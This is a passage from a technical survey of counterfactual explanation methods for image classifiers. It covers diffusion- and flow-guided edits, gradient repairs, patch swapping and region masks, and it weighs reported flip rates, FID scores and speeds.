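The program still has to carry the gradient from the clean picture back to the noisy one. Exact backpropagation would go through every denoising step and take too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues use the noising formula instead. If ε stays fixed, a change of 1 in the clean picture corresponds to a change of √aₜ in the noisy one, so

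gradient at the noisy image ≈ (1 / √aₜ) × gradient at the clean picture

This is an approximation because the noise the model removes depends on xₜ. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) describes DiME as backpropagating through the whole process, but the shortcut is meant to avoid that.

DiME is slow. It starts 60 steps from the clean end, so it needs 60 denoising steps for the first clean picture, 59 for the next, and so on, for a total of 1,830. This is in line with the roughly 1,800 model calls per edit that Jeanneret and colleagues report. If the edit fails to change the decision, DiME increases the classifier's weight and starts again. Its success on faces didn't carry over to ImageNet. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, DiME changed none of the decisions between sorrels and zebras, Persian and Egyptian cats, or cougars and cheetahs.

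### The one-step estimate and its limits

A diffusion model can also estimate the clean picture in a single call. Its network predicts the noise in the image, written ε̂(xₜ), and solving the noising formula for x₀ gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) ε̂(xₜ)) / √aₜ

This is Tweedie's formula. For a well-trained model, it gives the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, weighted by how likely each one is. An average of realistic images can be unrealistic, as the double exposure of the jay showed, so the estimate is blurry when xₜ is very noisy. The formula also multiplies errors in the predicted noise by √(1 − aₜ) / √aₜ, which is 3 at aₜ = 0.1.

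FastDiME, a successor to DiME, allows these errors in order to run faster. Its computation grows with the number of steps, while DiME's grows with the square of that number. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of roughly 20 times.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used the same estimate in a method called DVCE, but when an ordinary ImageNet classifier guided the model, the pictures hardly changed and the edits resembled adversarial examples. Denoising removes the mismatch between noisy images and a classifier trained on clean ones, but the classifier is still sensitive to faint patterns in clean photographs, the sensitivity that makes ordinary pixel searches fail.

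### Projection onto a cone

DVCE therefore brings in a robust classifier, using the cone projection that Ilanchezian and colleagues later applied to retinal photographs. Let v be the gradient of the ordinary classifier, w the gradient of the robust one, and θ the largest angle allowed between v and the push. If w is within θ of v, the program uses w unchanged. Otherwise it turns w towards v until the angle is exactly θ, and pushes in the direction

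u = cos θ · v/‖v‖ + sin θ · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. For v = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and θ = 30°, this gives u = (0.87, 0.5). As long as θ is below 90°, a small step along u raises the ordinary classifier's score, so the edit still works on the classifier it is meant to explain.

Augustin and colleagues also rescale the gradients, because their lengths differ greatly from one picture and classifier to another:

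push = 0.1 × (classifier gradient / its length) − 0.15 × (distance gradient / its length)

They multiply this push by the length of the predicted mean, so the same two weights work across images and classifiers. An earlier method, Blended Diffusion, needed new settings for each image. They use an l1 distance and start halfway through a 200-step process.

The cone projection requires a robust classifier trained on similar data, which may not exist for a hospital's private images. Farid and colleagues also report that this second classifier influences DVCE's edits. In the example above, the robust gradient contributes a quarter of the squared length of u, but that quarter may contain most of what a person can recognise. A successful edit therefore shows that the ordinary classifier responds to the complete change, but not necessarily to the visible part of it.

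### Filtering the gradient with the generator

Two other methods filter the classifier's gradient with the diffusion model, so they need no robust classifier. ACE runs an adversarial attack through the denoiser. At each step, it adds noise to the current image, denoises it and gives the result to the classifier. It then backpropagates the classifier's gradient through the denoising steps to the image. If J is the Jacobian of the whole denoising process, the update follows Jᵀ∇f, much as in a latent search. The denoiser removes most off-manifold changes before they reach the classifier, so they barely affect the score. Bender and colleagues explain that this suppresses them in the gradient.

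ACE adds an l1 or l2 penalty and finally restores the original pixels outside a mask. Unlike DiME, it backpropagates through the denoising steps. Its compute scales with the number of denoising steps multiplied by the number of attack steps.

LDCE, by Farid and colleagues, uses a diffusion model that works on compressed images. Compression alone did not prevent adversarial edits. Searching the autoencoder's latent space with the classifier's gradient, but without the diffusion model, produced imperceptible changes. Adding the diffusion model made the edits more meaningful, and a further filter was meant to remove the remaining noise.

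The filter relies on the fact that a diffusion model trained with class labels or captions contains an implicit classifier. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(k|x) = ∇ log p(x|k) − ∇ log p(x)

and the model can estimate both terms on the right by predicting the noise once with the target label and once without. LDCE divides the compressed image into patches and measures the angle between the two classifiers' gradients in each patch. Where the angle exceeds a threshold, it sets the gradient of the classifier under study to zero. The implicit classifier can therefore block a change but can't add one.

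Like Qiao and colleagues' penalty on spurious features, this filter can hide a flaw in the classifier. For example, if the diffusion model doesn't associate watermarks with "granny smith", LDCE could block the watermark that would expose the classifier's mistake. The filter works best when the classifier and the diffusion model have learned the same things about a class, which is also when the explanation is least surprising.

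### Erratic variation along the manifold

Even an edit that stays on the data manifold can mislead. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's score also fluctuates erratically between realistic images. In the film of the jay turning its head, the score for "jay" might dip for a few frames and recover. A search for the smallest realistic change could stop in that dip. The edited image would look real and change the classifier's decision, but it would reveal only a quirk in how the classifier scores one angle of the head. Theobald and colleagues found similar small peaks when they moved between the latent codes of two digits.

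A made-up example shows why the gradient is so vulnerable to this. Let s measure a smile, from 0 for a serious face to 1 for a broad grin, and let the classifier's score be

f(s) = s + 0.05 sin(100s)

The ripple adds at most 0.05 to the score, but it dominates the gradient because the slope is 1 + 5 cos(100s), which varies between −4 and 6. If the decision changes at a score of 0.5, a search that climbs from s = 0 in small steps gets stuck at s = 0.018, where the first ripple peaks. If the decision changes at 0.06, the search succeeds at s = 0.0125, about a fifth of the change that the overall trend would require. So the ripple can prevent a real edit or produce a false one. Averaging the slope over one full wave, a distance of about 0.063, gives exactly 1.

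The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues developed, applies this idea to images. Averaging the gradient over many neighbouring images at every step would take too long, so they train a smoother copy of the classifier in advance. The copy learns to reproduce the original's answers, a process known as distillation, with three additions to the training:

- adversarially perturbed images, which teach it to ignore small disturbances
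- MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so that the output changes gradually between them
- label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme values

The copy also has smoother activation functions. SCE follows the copy's gradient through the denoiser, much as ACE follows the classifier's ordinary gradient, but it stops only when the original classifier's decision changes. It undoes unneeded changes at every step rather than only at the end. When it makes a second edit of the same picture, it blocks the changes it made in the first.

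Bender and colleagues removed one part at a time to find out what each contributes. They used artificial images of a small square on a plain background, in which the background's brightness was misleadingly correlated with the square's. They checked the edits with a second imitation of the classifier, trained from a different random start. Gain is again the share of the classifier's remaining error that retraining on the edits removes.

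| Version | Flip rate | Flips confirmed by the second imitation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Without the smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100.0% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| Without blocking of earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Without smoothing, the search almost always got stuck, so the 50% in that row is based on very few edits. Without the diffusion model, the search changed the decision about half the time, but most of those edits did not change the second imitation's decision, which suggests they were adversarial. The diffusion model and smoothing therefore solve different problems, and the method needed both on these pictures.

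Smoothing made a smaller difference on photographs. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) compared several sources of gradients for edits that change whether a person looks blond. With the ordinary gradient, 44.4% of the flips also changed the answer of a smoothed classifier used to check the edits. With the gradient from a smoothed copy of the original classifier, 86.7% did. SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over several noisy copies of a picture, reached 80.0% without a second network. The comparison somewhat favours the smoothed copy, because it was trained in much the same way as the classifier that checked the edits.

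The smoothed copy is a better stand-in for the original classifier than an independently trained robust classifier, because it is trained on the original's outputs. But like a robust classifier, it can miss faint patterns that the original relies on.

### When the classifier pushes against the flow

All these repairs improve the classifier's gradient, but even a good gradient can disrupt the generator's work. CLEAR deals with this conflict. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move images along straight lines from noise to data. For a compressed image z and noise ε, the state at time t is

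zₜ = t z + (1 − t) ε

with pure noise at t = 0 and the clean image at t = 1. The network predicts the velocity v, whose target during training is z − ε, and generation follows that velocity in small steps. In a diffusion model, the direction of each step depends on the sampling procedure. A flow model gives the direction explicitly, so a program can compare the classifier's push with it.

CLEAR starts from a mixture of 60% original and 40% noise and takes 20 steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image as zₜ + (1 − t)v, decodes it, and computes the classifier's push u on the compressed image. If u points partly against v, CLEAR splits it into a part parallel to the flow and a part perpendicular to it:

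u∥ = (u·v / ‖v‖²) v, and u⊥ = u − u∥

It then removes a fraction β of the parallel part:

β = −cos(u, v) / τ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

û = u⊥ + (1 − β) u∥

CLEAR removes the parallel part of the push completely when −cos(u, v) reaches the threshold τ, normally 0.5. For a flow of v = (1, 0) and a push of u = (−0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1, the cosine is −0.6. The ratio −cos(u, v) / τ is then 1.2, so β is capped at 1 and CLEAR removes the whole parallel part, leaving û = (0, 0.8). For a push that opposes the flow less, u = (−0.3, 0.954), β is 0.6, so CLEAR keeps 40% of the parallel part and the push becomes (−0.12, 0.954). CLEAR would not change a push of (0.3, 0.954), because it does not oppose the flow.

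Finally, CLEAR multiplies û by the guidance strength, up to 8, and caps the result at the length of v. In the first example, the push grows from 0.8 to 1, and the image moves in the direction (1, 1).

Removing all of the push that opposes the flow would be a mistake, because the flow starts from a noisy version of the original and may lead back to something very similar. In that case, part of the edit has to oppose the flow. But the flow also leads from noise to a natural image, so pushing against it can leave the image unfinished. Zeng and colleagues' results for smiles are consistent with this. Keeping the entire push gave a flip rate of 99.7% and an FID of 4.47. Removing the whole opposing part whenever there was a conflict lowered the flip rate to 95.6% and the FID to 3.66. CLEAR, which removes only some of the opposing part, gave a flip rate of 99.6% and an FID of 2.18.

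Conflicts were common in all five of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, and became more frequent but usually weaker towards the end of generation. They were strongest at the start for changes such as sorrel to zebra, and peaked in the middle for smiles and age. CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part overall, so most conflicts must have been mild. Surprisingly, this small correction halves the FID. However, the ablation covers only the smile task, and the result is sensitive to the threshold. Raising τ to 1 brought the FID back up to 4.28.

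CLEAR also confines the edit to a region that it updates during generation. It is fast because it works on compressed images. It ran 58 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as the method in *MaskDiME* (2026), which steers a pixel-space diffusion model inside an adaptive mask. CLEAR uses publicly available models without further training, and Zeng and colleagues report low peak memory use.

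### Other ways around the difficulties

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice between DiME's clean pictures, which are slow to produce, and FastDiME's blurry ones. It trains a network called Pixel Mean Flow to predict a good clean picture from a noisy one in a single call. FiRe mixes the original with 40% noise and improves that noisy image up to 15 times, without moving through other noise levels. The classifier scores the clean prediction after each change. The push toward the target class weakens as its probability approaches 85%, and the search stops there.

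Staying at one noise level changed the decision more often than moving through the levels (95.2% against 90.3%) and lowered the FID from 31.5 to 19.1, with the same predictor, 15 steps and no masks in both cases. FiRe's masks and early-stopping rule accounted for most of the further drop to 2.0. As with CLEAR, 40% noise worked better than 20% or 60%.

FiRe makes 1,000 edits of small portraits in 6.37 minutes with moderate memory use, while MaskDiME would need about 19 minutes. However, FiRe needs a new predictor for each dataset, and training one for these portraits took 20.4 hours on four GPUs. Since FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 edits, a user who could otherwise have reused an existing diffusion model would have to make almost 100,000 edits to recover the training time. FiRe therefore suits large batches of similar images better than a few explanations.

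In CounterFlow, Sevellec and colleagues train a flow that leads directly from images of one class to images of another, without passing through noise. During training, they pair each source image with the target-class image whose VAE latent code is most similar, and teach the network the straight path between them. An additional loss rewards steps that make the classifier choose the target class, with increasing weight towards the end of the path. To make an edit, the program follows the flow for 40 steps without guidance.

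On CIFAR-10, an edit takes 1.73 billion arithmetic operations, about 1/900 as many as FastDiME. The network has 39 million parameters, or about 160 megabytes at standard precision. Sevellec and colleagues tested only images of 28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels. In most of the examples they show, the classifier's prediction changes early on the path, so the edit goes further than it needs to, and the remaining steps make the image more typical of the new class. Since the network learns its paths from pairs of real images, much of an edit may reflect how the classes differ in the data rather than what changes this classifier's prediction.

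Oueslati and colleagues solve the problem of noisy images by building a classifier into the generator. Their method, C-VCE, adds a layer to the denoising network that predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", from the noisy compressed image. Because this layer trains on noisy images, it has no trouble with them. A user changes a concept from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the noise both with the changed concepts c′ and with the concepts it infers itself:

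guided noise = (1 + w) ε̂(xₜ, c′) − w ε̂(xₜ)

where w is the guidance strength. An edit takes one pass through the denoising steps, with no clean picture to generate at each one, though Oueslati and colleagues still consider it slow.

The built-in concepts make C-VCE unlikely to produce anything rare in its training data. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, C-VCE changed a separate classifier's answer in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. They attribute the low rate to C-VCE staying on the data manifold, and the DVCE beards did look pasted on. But most of those beards changed the classifier's answer, and C-VCE's edits would not reveal that sensitivity. C-VCE mainly explains its own concept layer and uses the separate classifier only to help choose where the edit may fall.

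SCE-LITE-HQ removes the need to train a generator for each dataset. Zeid and Bender combine SCE's smoothed classifier and the one-step estimate with large existing models, Stable Diffusion 3 for portraits and PathLDM for tissue slides. Explaining a new classifier still requires training a smoothed copy of it, but this is much less work than training a generator. The method works on portraits of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, although they give no running times or memory figures.

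The higher resolution brought out details that are lost in smaller images. In edits towards "blond", SCE-LITE-HQ also turned people's eyes blue, whereas FastDiME, at a lower resolution, did not. Zeid and Bender conclude that the method exposed a feature that misleads the classifier. Blue eyes accompany blond hair in the portraits, but Stable Diffusion 3 may have learned the same association from its own training images. Changing only the eye colour in new portraits would help show whether the classifier relies on it.

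## Restricting the edit to part of the image

A guided diffusion edit can look like a photograph and still change things all over the picture, as the jay-to-bulbul edit did. Several methods therefore limit which parts of the image an edit can change. One of them, from 2019, takes its changes from a second photograph instead of generating any image content.

### Swapping patches with a real photograph

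*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu et al., 2019) starts with the photograph to be explained and a second photograph that the classifier assigns to the target class. It then searches for the smallest number of patches that change the classifier's prediction when copied from the second photograph into the first.

The swap takes place inside the network. A convolutional classifier turns a picture into a coarse grid of cells, each with a list of feature values for one part of the picture, and then computes the class scores from the whole grid. The bird classifier in this study has a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 values each. If F and F′ are the grids of the two photographs, with one row per cell, the edited grid is

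F* = (1 − a) ∘ F + a ∘ PF′

The vector a contains a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies each row by its entry in a. The matrix P rearranges the cells of F′, so a patch from anywhere in the second photograph can go anywhere in the first.

Two grids of 49 cells allow 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps. The program tries them all, keeps the one that raises the target class's score most, and repeats the search with the remaining cells until the decision flips. This took 5.3 swaps on average for similar species and 7.4 for random pairs. A faster version selects cells with fractions instead of zeros and ones so that it can follow a gradient. It found the same solution in about 80% of cases.

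The chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time, even though the search could have chosen cells that show only background. This suggests that the classifier tells species apart mainly by the birds themselves. The evidence is imprecise, because a cell this deep in a network also responds to a wide area around it. The paper's composite pictures, which paste one bird's patch onto another, are only illustrations, because the classifier's new prediction comes from the altered grid.

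Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the swaps help people learn to recognise birds. In each session, graduate students in machine learning studied two species with nine training photographs and then classified five more from memory. After a wrong answer in training, they saw the regions to swap, a heatmap of the area that mattered most to the classifier, or only a message that they were wrong. Test accuracy was 78.8% with the swaps, 74.3% with the heatmap and 71.1% with the message alone. The study had only 26 students, so these differences are weak evidence that the swaps help. The advantage over the message was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over the heatmap only at 51%.

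Some swaps made no sense, such as one that put one bird's long legs where the other's head had been. The two swapped regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time.

### Matching body parts

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, show a similar failure, in which the search replaces a wing with a head. Their remedy is to reward swaps between matching parts. For cell i of the original and cell j of the other photograph, the program maximises

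log p(k|F*) + λ log S(i, j)

where k is the target class, λ sets the weight of the match, and

S(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(uᵢ · u′ₗ / τ)

A separate network produces the descriptions uᵢ and u′ⱼ of cells i and j, and the sum runs over all cells l of the other photograph. S is close to 1 when cell j resembles cell i far more than the other cells do. The constant τ controls how sharply S peaks at the best match.

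The separate network learned from unlabeled images. The bird classifier's features worked poorly for matching because they separate different kinds of beak instead of grouping all beaks together.

Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search take patches from several photographs of the target class. They tested each change on birds:

| Version | Swaps between the same parts | Swaps needed | Seconds per edit |
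|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With the matching term | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, trying only the most similar 10% of pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Even the best version matches body parts in only about a third of swaps. Adding the matching term alone also increased the number of swaps needed, so some of the mismatched swaps must have changed the classifier's prediction more effectively.

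Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations remain faithful because the separate network never affects the classifier's predictions. Each completed edit changes the classifier's decision, but it no longer shows which swap would have changed the score most. Swapping a head in for a wing looks absurd to a person, but it may correctly show that the classifier's decision depends little on where a feature is.

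In a larger teaching study, 25 crowd workers learned to distinguish 155 pairs of species. With randomly selected images, they classified 80.5% of test images correctly after seeing the matched swaps and 76.7% after seeing swaps from the older method. The difference was larger on another set of images, at 82.1% against 64.3%, but the researchers had chosen that set because their method matched parts better on it, so the random selection is the fairer comparison.

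Swaps between matching parts can still land on the background, since a patch of leaves can match another patch of leaves. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) therefore segment the animal first in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They multiply a mask of the animal, with 1 inside and 0 outside, by a heatmap of each cell's importance to the original decision. The search skips every cell with a value of zero and starts with the most important of the rest.

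The swaps themselves improved only slightly. With a ResNet-50 trained on birds, the average number of swaps fell from 3.2 to 3.0, but the share between matching parts also fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.1%. The larger benefit was speed, as starting with the most important cells cut the total running time from 65 to 32 minutes in one test.

Zhang and colleagues call the excluded cells semantically meaningless, but a classifier may rely on the background. Goyal and colleagues' figure of 97% is informative only because their search could also have selected the background.

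### Restoring the original pixels

ACE, the method that runs an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, first lets the search change the whole picture. It then marks the areas that differ most from the original, keeps the edit there and restores everything else. Simply pasting the two together could leave visible seams, so ACE uses RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of an image with a diffusion model. RePaint adds noise to the picture and removes it step by step. At each step, it combines

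m ⊙ (the model's denoised image) + (1 − m) ⊙ (the original with matching noise)

where the mask m is 1 in the area to fill and 0 elsewhere. The two parts may not fit together at first. RePaint therefore adds some noise back and repeats the step many times, which gives the model a chance to adapt the new content to its surroundings.

The area that changed most isn't always the one that changed the classifier's decision. Luu and colleagues point out that the diffusion model may restyle unrelated parts of the scene more strongly than the classifier's gradient alters the relevant ones. ACE would then keep the wrong area. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer instead undoes unneeded changes at every step, so later steps don't build on them.

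Luu and colleagues' method, ECED, chooses the editable region before the search. It computes a class activation map, a heatmap of how much each part of the image contributes to the network's score for the original class, and makes every pixel where the map exceeds a threshold editable. ECED then runs a diffusion model on a compressed version of the image. It restores the background at each denoising step, much as RePaint does, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the region.

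A small step along the gradient still raises the target score when the entries outside the region are set to zero. Let u be the full gradient and v the version with those zeros. Every entry of v is either the same as in u or zero, so u · v = ‖v‖², which is positive unless v is zero everywhere. For example, if u = (3, 4, 12) and the region includes only the first two entries, v is (3, 4, 0). A small step along v raises the target score at a rate of 5 per unit of length, compared with 13 along u. The restricted edit therefore raises the score more slowly and may not flip the decision.

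Before the search starts, ECED adjusts the background's code and the decoder for each photograph to reduce reconstruction error in the background. Zeng and colleagues note that this extra work cancels part of the time saved by compression.

### Regions that move during the edit

A region that fits the original photograph may not fit the half-finished edit. A smile, for instance, changes the shape of the mouth and the area around it. *MaskDiME* therefore chooses the region again at every denoising step. It computes the classifier's gradient at the current clean picture, selects the pixels where the gradient is largest (5% of them for smiles and 10% for other tasks), and widens the selection slightly.

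MaskDiME uses this mask to limit changes to the noisy image. A second, smaller mask, usually half the size, determines which of those changes reach the clean image that the classifier receives next. As the image approaches the target class, the classifier's gradient weakens until the penalties for changing the original dominate. The smaller mask is meant to counteract this.

The paper compares several kinds of mask on edits that add or remove a smile:

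| Mask | FID | Flip rate | Facial attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.94 | 100.0% | 5.71 |
| Fixed | 4.21 | 99.7% | 2.98 |
| Moving, same mask for both images | 0.71 | 100.0% | 2.66 |
| Moving, smaller mask for the clean image | 0.71 | 100.0% | 2.78 |

As the paper acknowledges, edits that leave large areas unchanged can get better FID scores, so masking automatically brings some improvement over the unmasked version. The gap between fixed and moving masks is better evidence that moving the region helps, provided the masks were similar in size.

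CLEAR, Zeng and colleagues' flow-based method, also moves the region it edits. It uses a heatmap for the target class and keeps the strongest 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. It then keeps only the largest connected area of these pixels and widens it slightly. The classifier influences the edit only inside this region. At the end, CLEAR copies the original pixels back everywhere else, which removes any background errors caused by compression. The classifier receives a similar composite throughout the search.

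Zeng and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time:

| Version | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% |
| Region fixed at the start | 3.40 | 93.7% |
| Classifier sees the whole generated picture | 9.74 | 99.6% |
| Classifier's push acts everywhere | 6.42 | 92.8% |
| No copying back at the end | 3.52 | 99.6% |

When the push acts on the whole image, part of the edit probably forms outside the region and is lost when the original pixels are copied back at the end, which would explain the lower flip rate. The copying also guarantees that pixels outside the final region match the original exactly. Zeng and colleagues caution that this match doesn't confirm that the region is correct or that the edit joins smoothly with its surroundings.

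Moving the region can also interrupt an unfinished change, which is a particular problem for FiRe because it builds up its edit over repeated steps at one noise level. Zeng and colleagues therefore let its mask for the noisy image grow but never shrink. A separate mask with soft edges controls what appears in the clean image.

### Region-constrained edits as inpainting

Sobieski and colleagues make the region part of the definition of a counterfactual edit. Given an original image x₀, a target class k and a mask R that is 1 in the editable region, they look for realistic images x that satisfy two conditions:

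the classifier assigns x to k, and (1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x₀

The task is then inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of an image, but the result must also change the classifier's decision.

An ordinary diffusion model starts from noise over the whole picture, which leaves the classifier with little to recognise. Sobieski and colleagues instead use an Image-to-Image Schrödinger Bridge, a model that learns from pairs of masked and complete pictures how to turn one into the other. It starts from

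x₁ = (1 − R) ⊙ x₀ + R ⊙ z

where z is random noise. The surroundings are intact from the beginning, so the classifier can use them as context. At each step n, the bridge predicts the finished picture x̂₀ and moves the current picture towards it:

xₙ₋₁ = μx̂₀ + (1 − μ)(xₙ + sḡ)

Here ḡ is the processed gradient of the classifier and s is its strength. The weight μ rises to 1 at the last step, so the classifier's influence fades towards the end. Sobieski and colleagues think this may guard against adversarial details in the final steps.

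They also prefer a bridge trained on the same images as the classifier. A general model such as Stable Diffusion was trained on about 5 billion images, compared with about 1 million for an ImageNet classifier, so it could add something that was not in the classifier's training images. The classifier's output would then be a poor guide to how it normally classifies images.

Even with the bridge, using the classifier's gradient directly produced the unrealistic filling in the zebra-to-sorrel example. Sobieski and colleagues repaired the gradient and the starting point in four stages, and tested each stage on about 2,000 images of zebras and sorrels:

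| Repair | How it works | Effect in the zebra example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean estimate | The classifier sees the bridge's prediction of the finished picture instead of the noisy one | A shape resembling a sorrel appears |
| Smoothing | The Adam rule averages recent gradients and divides by their typical size | Missing parts of the horse appear |
| Normalisation | The program divides every gradient by the length of the first | Fewer artefacts and better colours |
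| Later start | The region begins as a mixture of the original content and noise | Subtler changes that preserve more of the original |

Smoothing was necessary because the gradient's length fluctuated widely from step to step. But at the usual guidance strength of 1, smoothing caused extreme artefacts unless the strength was reduced to about 0.01. Normalisation solved this problem by giving the first update a length of 1 and scaling the later ones to match.

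FID fell after every repair. Part of the final drop is automatic, because a later start keeps more of the original animal. This is also why the method needs no separate distance penalty.

To find out what the bridge contributes, Sobieski and colleagues combined their guidance with three inpainting methods based on ordinary diffusion models, including RePaint. These still flipped 96.0% to 99.6% of decisions between zebra and sorrel, but their FID was between 42.5 and 63.8, compared with 8.0 to 13.0 for the complete method, RCSB. The guidance can therefore flip decisions without the bridge, but the bridge makes the images much more realistic. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated for RePaint, because FID depends on the number of images and RePaint was so slow that the researchers tested it on only about 400. Each RePaint edit took 2,410 forward passes through its diffusion network, while RCSB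 needed 100.

### Choosing the region

RCSB can select the region to edit automatically. It first computes an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision. The default method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph. Simply keeping the highest-scoring pixels produces a scattered region.

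Sobieski and colleagues divide the image into square cells and add up the absolute values of the scores in each. They then select the highest-scoring cells until they have covered a chosen share of the image. In a photograph of a squirrel, the 16-by-16-pixel cells selected to cover 5% of the area fell only on the head.

A larger editable region makes the decision easier to flip but preserves less of the original image. For zebras and sorrels, the flip rate was 94.7% with 10% of the image editable, 97.4% with 20% and 99.7% with 30%. FID rose from 8.0 at 10% to 9.5 at 20% and 13.0 at 30%.

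The region can also come from a segmentation model that finds an object by name, or a user can draw it with a digital brush. Using hand-drawn regions, Sobieski and colleagues changed a classifier's prediction from cat to tiger by editing either the cat's paws or its snout.

Whether a fixed or a moving region works better depends on the images:

| Method | Region | Smile: FID | Smile: flip rate | Sorrel and zebra: FID | Sorrel and zebra: flip rate |
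|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with l1 distance | Chosen after the search | 3.21 | 95.0% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | Fixed before the search | 3.04 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | Moves | 2.51 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | Moves | 2.18 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

The moving regions do slightly better on faces, but RCSB produces much more realistic animals. CLEAR may change 30% of an ImageNet picture, whereas this version of RCSB changes 10%. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap in realism, since RCSB still has an FID of 13.0 at 30%. *MaskDiME* attributes part of its difficulty to noisy gradients, which can misplace the mask when a classifier distinguishes many classes.

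### What a confined edit shows about the decision

For the jay photograph, Sobieski and colleagues argue that one can "state with certainty" whether the new prediction comes from the changed head or the changed feathers. This is correct, because if everything outside the head is identical, the edit to the head must have changed the prediction. But it doesn't follow that the classifier originally recognised the jay by its head.

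Suppose the classifier scores "jay" 4 points above "bulbul", with 3 points coming from the head and 1 from the body. An edit that changes the body's contribution from 1 to −4 lowers the total to −1 and flips the decision, even though the body supplied only a quarter of the original evidence. This may be true of the jay photograph, since editing the head alone or the body alone flipped the answer.

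Sobieski and colleagues also ran an experiment with random regions, which shows how easily this can happen. They paired photographs with irregular masks that had nothing to do with the picture, and compared poorly placed regions with ones chosen by attribution:

| Region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–20% of the picture | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
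| Chosen by attribution, 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random, 20–30% of the picture | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Chosen by attribution, 30% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The numbers are flip rates. The RCSB paper presents the random masks as evidence that the method will work with whatever region a user draws, and it does. But if changing nearly any region can flip the decision, a successful flip is weak evidence that the region mattered to the original decision. It shows only that changing that region is enough to flip the decision, given the rest of the photograph.

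A comparison of eleven attribution methods gave similar results. With 20% of the image editable, regions chosen by three of the methods flipped between 86.0% and 88.4% of decisions between zebra and sorrel. Random masks of no greater area flipped 87.6% with the same settings. Integrated Gradients flipped about ten percentage points more, so the choice of region can help, but a high flip rate alone doesn't show that an attribution map is right.

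The random masks don't show that changing the background alone is enough, because many of them probably covered part of the animal. The bridge can also add features of the target class where there were none before.

A different test for what the original decision depended on is to let the bridge refill the region without guidance from the classifier and measure how far the original class's score falls. Refilling other regions of the same size would show whether that fall is unusual. If the unguided filling already flips the decision, the features in the guided edit may not have been necessary to flip it.

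### Where masks fall short

Restricting edits to an object with a mask rules out the background as an explanation before the search begins, so it could hide a flaw such as the "granny smith" watermark. The editable region can also cover the surroundings. In one photograph of a volcano by the sea, Sobieski and colleagues allowed changes only to the shore. The prediction changed from "volcano" to "seashore" when the water became lighter and stone-like shapes appeared. Searching the object and the background separately can reveal a reliance on the background that an object mask alone would hide.

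An automatically chosen region depends on the heatmap used to choose it. ECED's heatmap marks evidence of the original class, while CLEAR's marks evidence of the target class. In the jay photograph, ECED might select the blue feathers and CLEAR the part that already looks most like a bulbul. Neither region is necessarily wrong, but the resulting edits would explain different things. A heatmap can also miss a place where adding something new would matter, as with the grid in the "white shark" edits.

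Large changes of shape are difficult because the new object does not fit inside the old one's outline. Luu and colleagues turn an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat by giving it longer, fluffier fur. A mask that follows the short-haired cat exactly would cut that fur off at the edge. Widening the mask makes room for the fur but also allows more of the background to change.

Very large regions also cause problems for the inpainting model. The bridge that Sobieski and colleagues used was trained on masks covering 20% to 30% of the picture, and its performance began to decline at around 40%. Their test with automatically outlined animals excluded every photograph in which the mask covered more than 40%, so its flip rates of about 99% don't cover close-ups in which the animal fills most of the frame.

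The mask can also contain both object and background. A square cell over the jay's head may include some of the leaves behind it, and the edit can change both. Even a perfect outline of the head contains the beak, the eye and the colour of the feathers, so the viewer still can't tell which of them mattered. A mask also doesn't prevent faint adversarial patterns inside the region. Smaller regions would separate some of these changes, but they make the decision harder to flip. In the tests with zebras and sorrels, reducing the region from 30% to 10% of the picture lowered the flip rate by five points, even though the researchers had doubled the guidance strength.

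## What the scores measure and whether the edit describes the classifier

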